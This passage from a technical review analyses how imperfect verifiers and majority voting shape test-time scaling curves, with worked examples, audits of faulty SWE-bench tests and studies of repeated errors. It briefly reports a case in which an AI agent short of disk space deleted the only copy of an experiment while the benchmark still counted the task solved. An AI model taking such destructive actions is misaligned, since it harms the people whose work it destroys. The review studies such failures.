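Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when a false acceptance does harm, as a hidden bug in deployed software would. A correct program earned 1 point, a false acceptance lost a set number of points, and finding no acceptable program scored 0. With a four-point penalty for false acceptances, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the scoring didn't penalize additional attempts. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

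These curves turn down because of the cost. Without it, neither the success rate for each question nor the average ever falls as N grows. The decline also requires a mixture of easy and hard questions. At a cost of four, an attempt in the example above is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.40 on an easy question and 0.01 − 4 × 0.0495 = −0.19 on a hard one. After two attempts, too few easy questions remain to make up for the losses on the hard ones, so the best number of attempts is two. The verifier applies no more selection pressure at larger N, so this decline is not overoptimization, though it is easy to mistake for it.

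False acceptances also depend on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar analysed HumanEval programs from 17 models and found that F, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, ranged from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. An experimenter who changes the model therefore has to measure F again. Weaker models' accepted programs are still more often wrong, because weaker models write so many more wrong programs. For example, if the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, about 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3 per cent of the strong model's.

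*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) is about how to choose a model's own solutions to mathematics problems as training examples. Rao, Yu and colleagues generated up to eight solutions per problem with Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the key. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution. Mathematicians with doctorates re-evaluated 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from.

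| Attempts needed | False acceptances, human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the increase from 28 to 35 per cent, but probably not the increase from 28 to 49 per cent. The two language models' results showed the same trend in samples of 1,000 solutions per group, although the models flagged far fewer false acceptances than the experts did.

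Many of the falsely accepted solutions reached the right number through faulty reasoning. One solution from a Llama model computes 2.42, breaks down into meaningless words and then gives the accepted answer, 2.414. Someone who needs only the final number might count that as a success, so the false-acceptance rate depends on whether the true objective includes sound reasoning.

Rao and colleagues also prove that, when exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected chance that it is a false acceptance rises with N. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, that F is the same for all problems, and that every value of q is equally likely beforehand. An F of 0.05 illustrates why, since the verifier would then accept an average of one attempt in 20 even if the model could not solve the problem.

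### Checking the same answer again

Checking each answer several times reduces a verifier's random error, which makes its verdict on the same answer vary from one call to the next. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria each made a language model better at judging agents' work, and that better judging improved best-of-N selection. Repetition does not remove systematic error, where the verifier is wrong about an answer most of the time.

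Iyengar gives each answer its own probability that a single call to the judge will accept it. A majority vote over many calls almost always accepts an answer if this probability is above one half and almost never does if it is below. A wrong answer that the judge accepts 20 per cent of the time will therefore almost certainly fail the vote, while one it accepts 75 per cent of the time will almost certainly pass.

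In Iyengar's example, 40 per cent of the model's answers are correct. The judge accepts 90 per cent of these on every check and rejects the rest on every check, so T is 0.9 for any number of checks. It accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers with probability 0.75 each, and the other 40 per cent with probability 0.05 each. A single check therefore has F = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47, while a majority vote over many checks has F = 0.6. Moving from a single check to the majority vote lowers the ceiling on resampling from 0.561 to 0.500.

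The ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer 60 per cent of the time, majority voting raises T from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling from 0.460 to 0.526. In general, k checks lower the ceiling if they multiply F by a larger factor than T. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the MATH-500 mathematics problems but not on GPQA.

The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. If the system accepts an answer only when it passes all ten checks, F falls to about 0.034 and the ceiling in the first example rises to about 0.95. But if the judge accepts each correct answer only 60 per cent of the time, hardly any correct answers pass all ten checks, and the same rule lowers the ceiling to about 0.11.

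Verifiers often make systematic errors. Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and that verification helped least when a model checked its own work. A judge from a different model family usually helped more.

Some checks also leave out part of what people want. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 records of AI agents working on long tasks. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. The researchers also asked six leading models to judge whether runs had failed. All six were biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing too many failures. Repeating a check can't correct such a bias, but a verifier trained for the task may. The researchers trained a small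 model to find mistakes, and using it to choose among an agent's runs on TerminalBench raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent.

### Verification as a second budget

The compute used to check answers is separate from the compute used to generate them. Iyengar compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between the two, where each call to a judge used as much compute as generating a new answer. On GPQA, the success rate was 2.58 percentage points below that of the best division when every answer was checked once, and 3.84 points below when every answer was checked nine times. On MATH-500, the differences were 0.10 and 1.69 points.

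An experimenter should vary the number of answers drawn and the number of checks per answer one at a time. Drawing more answers while keeping the number of checks per answer fixed extends the search without changing T and F. Running more checks on each answer in a fixed set changes T and F, and therefore the scoring function. If both budgets grow together, a rise in performance may come from finding better answers or from judging them better, and a plateau may occur because a gain in one offsets a loss in the other.

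### Correct answers that fail the check

When the verifier that chooses the output makes false rejections but no false acceptances, the system mainly needs more attempts. With F = 0, the success rate is 1 − (1 − qT)^N, so halving T has the same effect as halving q, and more attempts make up for it. The loss is greatest when few attempts are allowed. Iyengar found that a language-model verifier lowered one agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent when the agent had a single attempt at each software repair, because the verifier rejected correct repairs.

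A strict verifier can therefore be worse than a lenient one when there are few attempts and better when there are many. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking the work of web agents. Programs written by a language model accepted 77.8 per cent of valid results and 3.5 per cent of failures. Direct judgments by the model accepted 98.6 per cent of valid results and 31.7 per cent of failures. If these rates held for every attempt at a question with q = 0.5, the direct judgments would give the higher success rate with one or two attempts, and the programs would give the higher rate with three or more. The ceilings would be 0.76 for the direct judgments and 0.96 for the programs.

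No compute budget helps if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happened in practice, but more recent work with verifiers written by language models shows that it does. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports that false rejections were concentrated in verifiers that rejected every valid solution. In a targeted review, it traced 119 false rejections to unjustified checks in 16 verifiers, such as rejecting a permitted data format or a tool call that the user had authorised. *Veritas* (2026) tested its system for writing verifiers on 33 TerminalBench tasks. The verifiers rejected 97 per cent of submissions that did nothing, but accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions.

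False rejections do more damage to a budget test when they come from the check that grades it. A model may answer a question correctly at every budget and still score zero each time, which looks like an objective failure or a proposal limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

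- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
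- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

The percentages apply only to tasks that were difficult for o3, but they still amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Faulty tests could account for many of the apparent proposal limits that Sunkaraneni and colleagues encountered on this benchmark, although the two sets of tasks may not be the same.

Solving a faulty task can be misleading too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Extra attempts at such a task may measure how likely the model is to recall the original solution rather than its ability to find one.

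A later audit found some tests that were too strict and others that let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement, are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers counted 249. The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The best models already passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

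Faulty items cause a growing share of failures as a system improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model fails 40 per cent of the other 950 at a small budget and 5 per cent at a large one. The wrong keys cause 12 per cent of the recorded failures at the small budget and about half at the large one. The failures that remain at the large budget are therefore the ones most worth checking by hand.

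Researchers tend to blame the model first when a verifier is at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, 24 of which caused false rejections and two false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model. Running the reference solution through the tests would catch some defects of this kind, but not the strict tests that OpenAI found, because the tests' developers had written them for that solution. Catching those requires running a second valid solution that is written differently.

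## Why majority-vote accuracy can rise and then fall

Majority voting is also a search, but it needs no verifier because the system returns the model's most frequent answer. The model gives each possible answer with some probability, and as votes accumulate, each answer's share of the vote approaches that probability. A larger vote therefore finds the model's most common answer, or mode, more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier".

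The scoring function here is the model's probability of giving each answer, so the highest-scoring answer is the mode. If the mode is right but another answer wins a small sample of votes, the system has a search failure, which more votes will fix. If the mode is wrong, the system has an objective failure, and with enough votes it will return the wrong answer almost every time.

### Questions with two possible answers

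Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and each vote is right with probability q, independently of the others. With 2n + 1 votes, the majority is right if at least n + 1 of them are. The chance of this is the majority polynomial,

P_n(q) = sum over j from n + 1 to 2n + 1 of C(2n + 1, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(2n + 1 − j)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One vote gives P_0(q) = q, and three votes give P_1(q) = 3q² − 2q³. Three votes raise a question with q = 0.8 to 0.896 and lower one with q = 0.3 to 0.216. Even numbers of votes add nothing new, because if the system breaks ties at random, 2n votes are exactly as accurate as 2n − 1.

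Two extra votes can reverse the result only when the tally is as close as it can be.

1. If n of the 2n + 1 votes are right, the majority is wrong by one vote, and two more right votes reverse it. This happens with probability C(2n + 1, n) × q^n × (1 − q)^(n+1) × q².
2. If n + 1 are right, two more wrong votes reverse the result. This happens with probability C(2n + 1, n + 1) × q^(n+1) × (1 − q)^n × (1 − q)².
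3. The two values of C are equal, so subtracting the second probability from the first gives

P_{n+1}(q) − P_n(q) = C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (q(1 − q))^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

Liu (2026) builds a general theory of voting curves on this identity in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*. The factor 2q − 1 sets the direction of change. It is positive when q is above 1/2 and negative when q is below, so accuracy on any one question either never falls or never rises as votes are added. The factor (q(1 − q))^(n+1) sets how long the change lasts. The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2, and raising it to a higher power shrinks it fastest for questions where q is far from 1/2.

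### Easy and hard questions together

Average accuracy can change direction even though accuracy on each question cannot. For example, suppose 60 per cent of the questions in a set have q = 0.8 and 40 per cent have q = 0.3.

| Votes | Questions with q = 0.8 | Questions with q = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.6000 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.6240 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.6305 |
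| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.6304 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.6100 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.6000 |

By the increment identity, the accuracy gained on the easy questions at each step, divided by the accuracy lost on the hard ones, is

(0.6 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.4) × (0.16/0.21)^(n+1) = 2.25 × 0.762^(n+1)

This ratio is 1.71 for the step from one vote to three, 1.31 from three to five and 0.995 from five to seven, and the losses are larger at every later step. The gains are larger at first because there are more easy questions and their single-vote accuracy is further from 1/2, but that distance also means they soon have little left to gain. The hard questions are nearer to 1/2, so their accuracy keeps falling for longer.

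The rise is only three percentage points. Accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so an experimenter could easily miss both the rise and the fall. Using the same questions at every budget makes the comparison more precise.

Statisticians had already described this effect in random forests, in which many decision trees vote on how to classify each case. Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*, found that on some datasets the error rate fell steeply as they added trees, then rose to a plateau. This happens when nearly every tree is right about most cases, but slightly more than half are wrong about a few others.

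They also proved that the pattern disappears if one measures the squared error of the vote share instead of counting wrong decisions. With T independent votes, the average squared gap between the share of right votes and 1 is (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)/T, which shrinks with every extra vote. So on a hard question, extra votes make the decision worse while making the vote share a better estimate of the model's probability of a right answer. The fall in accuracy therefore comes from the objective rather than the search.

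### The explanation for language models

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, applied this explanation to language models after they saw GPT-3.5's accuracy rise and then fall as they added votes. They analysed a mixture in which a fraction α of the questions are easy, with success probability p₁ above 1/2, and the rest are hard, with success probability p₂ below 1/2. The first step, from one vote to three, raises the average if

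α × p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1) > (1 − α) × p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂)

On later steps, the group with p nearer to 1/2 determines whether the curve rises or falls. If that is the hard group, which happens when p₁ + p₂ > 1, a curve that rises on the first step eventually falls. If it is the easy group, a curve that falls on the first step eventually rises. In all other cases the curve never changes direction.

The theorem printed in the paper lists some of these conditions under the wrong patterns. It implies that accuracy in the 60/40 example rises forever, but the increment formula in the paper's proof gives the conditions above.

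Accuracy can also fall and then rise as votes are added, which can be just as misleading as a rise followed by a fall. Chen and colleagues simulated this with success probabilities of 0.65 on easier questions and 0.1 on harder ones. If 40 per cent of the questions are easier, average accuracy is 0.320 with one vote, 0.304 with three, 0.311 with five and 0.322 with seven, and it approaches 0.4 as the number of votes grows. Someone who compared only one vote with three would conclude that voting lowers accuracy.

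For mixtures that rise and then fall, they also derived the best number of votes, up to rounding:

K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1)/((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the 60/40 example this is 2 × log 2.25/log 1.3125, or 5.96. That rounds to six votes, which are exactly as accurate as five if the system breaks ties at random. In simulations of 15 mixtures, with α, p₁ and p₂ estimated from 100 questions, the predicted best number of votes matched the observed one for all 15 and ranged from 1 to 30. The simulated questions satisfied the formula's assumptions, so this result checks the algebra and the estimation but gives no evidence that real questions come in two levels of difficulty.

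In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the researchers collected 400 answers to each multiple-choice question and drew votes from them at random. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, the published version of the paper, shows accuracy rising and then falling on a set of high-school physics questions as the number of votes increases. More votes raised accuracy on 53 per cent of these questions and lowered it on the other 47 per cent. When the model first discarded the answers it judged wrong and the vote counted only the rest, accuracy on the same questions fell before it rose. On one fact-checking question, the model gave the correct verdict 34 per cent of the time and "not enough evidence" 56 per cent of the time, so a large vote produces the wrong verdict.

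GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model, shows the same split when it votes as a judge. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), it decided whether coding agents' work met each of a list of criteria. Its average accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. The judge was right more often than not on 80.2 per cent of the criteria. On the other 19.8 per cent, its accuracy dropped from 10.5 per cent with one vote to 4.4 per cent with five and zero with nine. The last figure had to be zero because the researchers sorted the criteria by the same nine judgments, and a majority vote is wrong when fewer than half the judgments are right. The split still explains why average accuracy rose and then fell.

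### What a whole curve identifies

Liu asks what someone could learn about a set of questions from its average accuracy at every number of votes. The answer depends on a symmetry between questions with success probabilities q and 1 − q. A majority is right on the second kind as often as it is wrong on the first, so P_n(1 − q) = 1 − P_n(q). If a set has equal numbers of both kinds, their average accuracy is 1/2 at every number of votes, so they don't affect where the curve rises or falls.

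Only the imbalance at each distance from 1/2 remains, meaning how far the questions above 1/2 outweigh those equally far below it. Liu calls the record of these imbalances the signed voting signature, and proves that the signature and the whole curve determine each other. Two populations of questions therefore share a curve exactly when one can be turned into the other by adding or removing symmetric pairs and questions with q exactly 1/2.

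For example, suppose that 80 per cent of the questions in one population have q = 0.7 and 20 per cent have q = 0.3. In another, 60 per cent have q = 0.7 and 40 per cent have q = 0.5. Both populations have an average accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6 × P_n(0.7), which climbs from 0.62 towards 0.8 as n grows. But the first population includes questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, which make up a fifth of the total, while the second has none.

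A flat curve is just as ambiguous. Accuracy stays at 0.75 however many votes are taken if the model is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, but also if it is always right on half and guesses at random on the others.

Some curves belong to only one population. Liu's example is a mixture with 60 per cent of questions at 0.8 and 40 per cent at 0.3. No questions lie at the mirror-image values of 0.2 and 0.7, so there is no symmetric part to rearrange. The curve is unique to that population only if it is complete and exact, and no experiment can measure such a curve.

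The limit of the curve is the share of questions with q above 1/2, plus half the share with q exactly 1/2. In general, accuracy at a finite set of budgets does not determine this limit. Accuracy approaches 1 on a question with q = 0.51 and 0 on a question with q = 0.49, but after 101 votes it is still about 0.58 on the first and 0.42 on the second. Where the curve goes next depends on close questions like these, whose votes do not settle within a few dozen samples. Bay and Yearick (2026) say in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote does settle that quickly, which may be true of most questions.

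Liu also constructs a population whose curve changes direction infinitely often, because its imbalances alternate in sign ever closer to 1/2. The rises and falls of any voting curve add up to at most 1/2, so the later ones in such a curve must become very small.

### What a fall proves

With two possible answers, going from one odd number of votes to a larger one never lowers accuracy on a question that the model answers correctly with probability q ≥ 1/2. So if average accuracy falls over such an increase, the model must answer some questions wrong more often than right (q < 1/2). This error is systematic because it comes from the model's answer distribution, not from an unlucky sample of votes.

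The size of the fall also gives a minimum for the share of questions with a wrong majority. Majority accuracy on a question with q below 1/2 is always below 1/2, so it can fall by less than 50 percentage points between any two budgets. An average fall of three points therefore requires more than 6 per cent of the questions to have a wrong majority. The true share can be much higher. In the 60/40 example, accuracy falls by about three points from its peak to its limit, and 40 per cent of the questions have a wrong majority.

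Even if majority-vote accuracy rises or stays flat, the model's most common answer may still be wrong on some questions, because different populations of questions can produce the same curve. Average accuracy can even rise while accuracy falls on most questions, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for two small models on hard science questions.

Drawing a conclusion from a fall in accuracy requires the same assumptions as under best-of-N, including that the outside judge is accurate. If the answer key is wrong, a model that usually gives the right answer appears to get steadily worse as the number of votes grows.

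### What a few repeats can reveal

Suppose an experimenter has J answers to each of many questions and counts the correct answers to each question. Liu proves that the distribution of these counts determines average accuracy for every odd number of votes up to J. Beyond J, populations of questions with the same distribution of counts can have different accuracies. Testing more questions makes the estimates more precise but does not remove this limit. With five answers to each question in the 60/40 example, the experimenter would see accuracy rise from 0.600 with one vote to 0.624 with three and 0.6305 with five, but could not be sure how it would change with more votes.

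The counts for each question can still distinguish populations with the same voting curve. The two populations whose accuracy climbs from 0.62 towards 0.8 have the same accuracy at every budget, but two answers to the same question are both right 41 per cent of the time in one population and 39.4 per cent in the other. An experimenter looking for systematic errors should therefore keep the results for each question as well as the average.

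*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) works out how much two answers per question can establish. In the 60/40 example, both answers are right for 42 per cent of questions, exactly one for 36 per cent and neither for 22 per cent. At least two other populations would give the same percentages.

| Population | One vote | Three votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
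| 60% at q = 0.8, 40% at q = 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.600 |
| 8/11 at q = 0.45, 3/11 always right | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.273 |
| 6/7 at q = 0.7, 1/7 always wrong | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.857 |

Liu's formulas show that, given these pairs of answers, three-vote accuracy could be as low as 0.582 or as high as 0.672. As the number of votes grows, accuracy could approach any limit from 0.24 to 0.96. Two answers per question are therefore enough to estimate the accuracy of three votes fairly well, but not that of a hundred.

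Three votes are guaranteed to beat one in every population compatible with the pair frequencies exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Since the right answer in a pair with only one is equally likely to come first or second, this condition means that when the first answer is wrong, the second is more likely to be right than wrong.

In the worst case for three votes, some questions are always answered correctly and all the others share a single value of q, as in the second row of the table. That value equals the chance that a second answer is right when the first was wrong. If it is above 1/2, three votes improve accuracy even in the worst case. In the 60/40 example it is 0.45, so the guarantee fails, although three votes do help.

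Data with only one answer per question can never guarantee that voting will improve accuracy, because the model might always be right on some questions and always wrong on the rest. A guaranteed gain also does not rule out systematic errors. The population with 80 per cent of questions at 0.7 and 20 per cent at 0.3 meets the two-answer condition by 42 per cent to 17 per cent, but the majority answer is wrong on a fifth of its questions.

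Liu tested the method on two yes-or-no tasks: deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For one setting per task, chosen beforehand, Liu used pairs of answers from 6,144 examples to calculate the minimum accuracy gain from three votes. The gains were at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, at a nominal confidence of 95 per cent. Liu then collected a third answer on 1,024 of the examples and measured gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points.

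The rate at which two answers disagree can also show that voting is pointless, because three votes change accuracy by at most half that rate. Two answers from Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature disagreed on only about 0.6 per cent of examples in one task. Allowing for sampling error, three votes could raise its accuracy by at most 0.46 points. Its consistent answers could still be wrong. In another comparison on the same task, Phi-4-mini trailed Llama 3.1-8B by 0.86 points with one vote and led by 1.04 points with five. Phi-4-mini used a much higher temperature, so its answers varied more and voting could remove more errors.

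### More than two possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers. The system then returns the answer with the most votes, which need not be a majority, so accuracy depends on how the wrong votes are distributed as well as on q. If q = 0.45 and all the wrong votes go to one answer with probability 0.55, accuracy is 0.425 with three votes and approaches 0 as the number of votes grows. If the wrong votes divide equally between two answers, accuracy is 0.493 with three votes, with ties broken at random, and approaches 1 because each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.275.

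*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a more extreme example. On each call, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, no answer with probability 0.1 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A vote of 16 calls, with ties going to the wrong answer, is right 7.4 per cent of the time. If the 0.6 is instead split evenly among 32 wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7 per cent of the time, although each call is still right with probability 0.3.

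They prove that merging wrong answers can never improve the result of a vote, and they improve a vote by making the wrong answers more varied. On a word-sorting task, they shuffled the input words differently for each call so that the model would not keep making the same mistake. The vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, while single-call accuracy hardly changed. Shuffling changes the proposal distribution, so this gain does not show what more votes would have done with the original input.

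As the number of sampled answers grows, average accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right, apart from exact ties. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. If the system breaks ties at random, a fall in accuracy shows that the most common answer to some questions is wrong. When one more vote is added, the gains from tallies in which the correct answer is one vote behind cancel the losses from those in which it is one vote ahead, so the net change comes only from ties for the lead. In a tie between k answers that includes the correct one, each tied rival j contributes (q − p_j)/k to the average change in the chance of success, where q is the probability of the correct answer and p_j is that of the rival. If no wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, none of these terms is negative, so the extra vote cannot lower expected accuracy.

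With only two possible answers, accuracy can rise and then fall only over a mixture of questions, but with more answers it can do so on a single question. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.42, and many others share the remaining 0.18. Three votes raise the accuracy from 0.40 to about 0.425, because the scattered errors rarely match. But with enough votes, the answer at 0.42 wins almost every time. Sorting questions by whether their accuracy rises over the first few votes would wrongly group this one with questions whose most likely answer is correct.

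### Nearly right and never right

On a question with two possible answers, majority-vote accuracy approaches zero as attempts are added if q = 0.45, and is always zero if q = 0, but the two failures need different fixes. When q = 0.45, ten attempts will include the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time, so a good verifier could pick it out, and a slightly better prompt might make it the most common answer. When q = 0, no verifier can help because the right answer is never among the candidates.

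The two questions also have different voting curves. At q = 0.45, accuracy falls slowly and is still about 0.16 after 101 votes. At q = 0, accuracy is zero at every number of votes, so the question lowers the average but doesn't contribute to any rise or fall. On any question with two possible answers, accuracy can fall by at most q between one vote and the limit of many votes. If the model is wrong 99 per cent of the time on a question, accuracy on it can fall by only one percentage point, so a falling curve is least likely to reveal the errors a model makes most consistently.

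## What measured voting curves show about repeated errors

Researchers can look for wrong majorities directly by collecting many answers to each question and computing a voting curve for each question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna did this for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions with four options each. Each model answered every question at least 64 times. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer.

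| Model and questions | Accuracy, one vote | Accuracy, 64 votes | Questions made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 198 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, all 198 | 0.273 | 0.313 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 151 held out | 0.318 | 0.318 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, 151 held out | 0.252 | 0.305 | 65.6% |

Voting raised both models' average accuracy on the full benchmark but lowered their accuracy on most of the questions. This can happen because a question can lose only the accuracy it started with, while a question that starts at 40 per cent can gain 60 points if the model's most common answer is correct. Qwen's accuracy on individual questions fell by as much as 47 points and rose by as much as 66. On the held-out questions, its gains and losses cancelled out, so an experimenter who saw only the average would have concluded that voting had no effect.

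Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before analysing the other 151. One prediction, that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions, held by a wide margin for both models, but it was an easy prediction to meet with models this weak. Judging by its accuracy with 64 votes, Qwen's most common answer was wrong on about 63 per cent of the full set. Voting lowers accuracy on nearly all such questions, except those the model never gets right. The study is more useful as a measurement of how many failures were objective failures than as a test of this prediction.

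### Agreement as a warning sign

A system could avoid some of this harm if votes were more divided when the majority was wrong. For Qwen, the most common answer was right on 52.5 per cent of questions where at least three quarters of the votes agreed, and on 27.7 per cent where between half and three quarters agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6 and 33.3 per cent, although the first comes from only 35 questions.

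Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws eight answers, returns the most common one if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise takes 64 votes. Its accuracy was within 0.002 of always taking 64 votes, so it saved computation without avoiding the errors. The probability of the answer token was no better guide to which of several conflicting answers to trust. Even when one of Qwen's answers disagreed with the majority, the model typically assigned that answer a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next best option. The reasoning before the answer letter apparently settles the choice.

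Later versions of the paper withdrew or weakened several claims. The original version explained the failed warning signs by arguing that confidence does not indicate correctness. The revised paper limits this claim to answers to the same question, because across different questions, answers with higher answer-token confidence are correct slightly more often. It does not explain why agreement failed as a warning sign. It also marks one comparison as unsupported. In that comparison, a method for predicting the best number of votes, based on Chen and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard questions, had seemed to beat a simple alternative, but the most favourable verdict held in only 14 of 20 reruns.

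High agreement can also be misleading in a larger model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using their own prompts and drawing 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of the recorded votes, and 48 per cent of those confident majorities were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 per cent of votes and was wrong in 36 per cent of those, so the larger model was more consistent but not more accurate.

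Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve sets of results that Ding examined (0.20 to 0.59). The students did not record which model versions they used. When Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, and the two were equally accurate.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

The two models in Bahuguna's study write out steps but are not reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of thought. An attempt to extend the study to reasoning models failed for lack of money. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used its entire allowance of 4,096 tokens without reaching an answer.

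Qwen3 models make a cleaner comparison possible because a user can switch their reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the two modes at two model sizes, with eight answers to each of 1,171 questions. With four further models from other families, the study covers 74,944 answers. For each question, Althoubi calculated the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the matching rate is

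C = sum over a of n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose two of eight answers are right, four wrongly give 12, and two wrongly give 15. Of the 15 pairs of wrong answers, 7 match, so C is 0.47, and the vote returns 12. If the six wrong answers were all different, C would be 0 and the two right answers would win.

The table gives the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. "Mostly wrong" means that fewer than half of the eight answers were right.

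| Benchmark | Matching rate, reasoning off | Matching rate, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The matching rate also rose on all five benchmarks for the 32-billion-parameter model. This could simply be because reasoning eliminates the easier errors and leaves harder questions, on which wrong answers might be more alike anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The rate rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. Only three of the nine increases were statistically clear on their own, and all nine come from two sets of weights, so the evidence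 is mainly that the rate rose every time.

Matching errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also leaves far fewer questions on which most answers are wrong. On MATH-500, moving from one vote to eight removed about a quarter of the errors both for the four reasoning models and for the four others. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to fix.

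A more direct comparison uses questions where some answers were right but most were wrong. Across all five benchmarks, the vote picked the right answer on 9.8 per cent of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

A small gain from voting is therefore weak evidence about why a model fails. It may mean that few errors remain or that the remaining errors repeat, and only the answers to individual questions can show which. Repeated wrong answers also settle a vote sooner, so a reasoning model's curve may level off after a few votes without its errors being corrected. Switching on reasoning changes the probability of each answer, and those probabilities are the scoring function in majority voting, so the curves with reasoning on and off do not show one system at two search budgets.

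Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a warning sign for Bahuguna, and they may be part of the reason. Switching on a reasoning mode can't have contributed, because Bahuguna's models had no such mode.

### How much agreement a fixed preference explains

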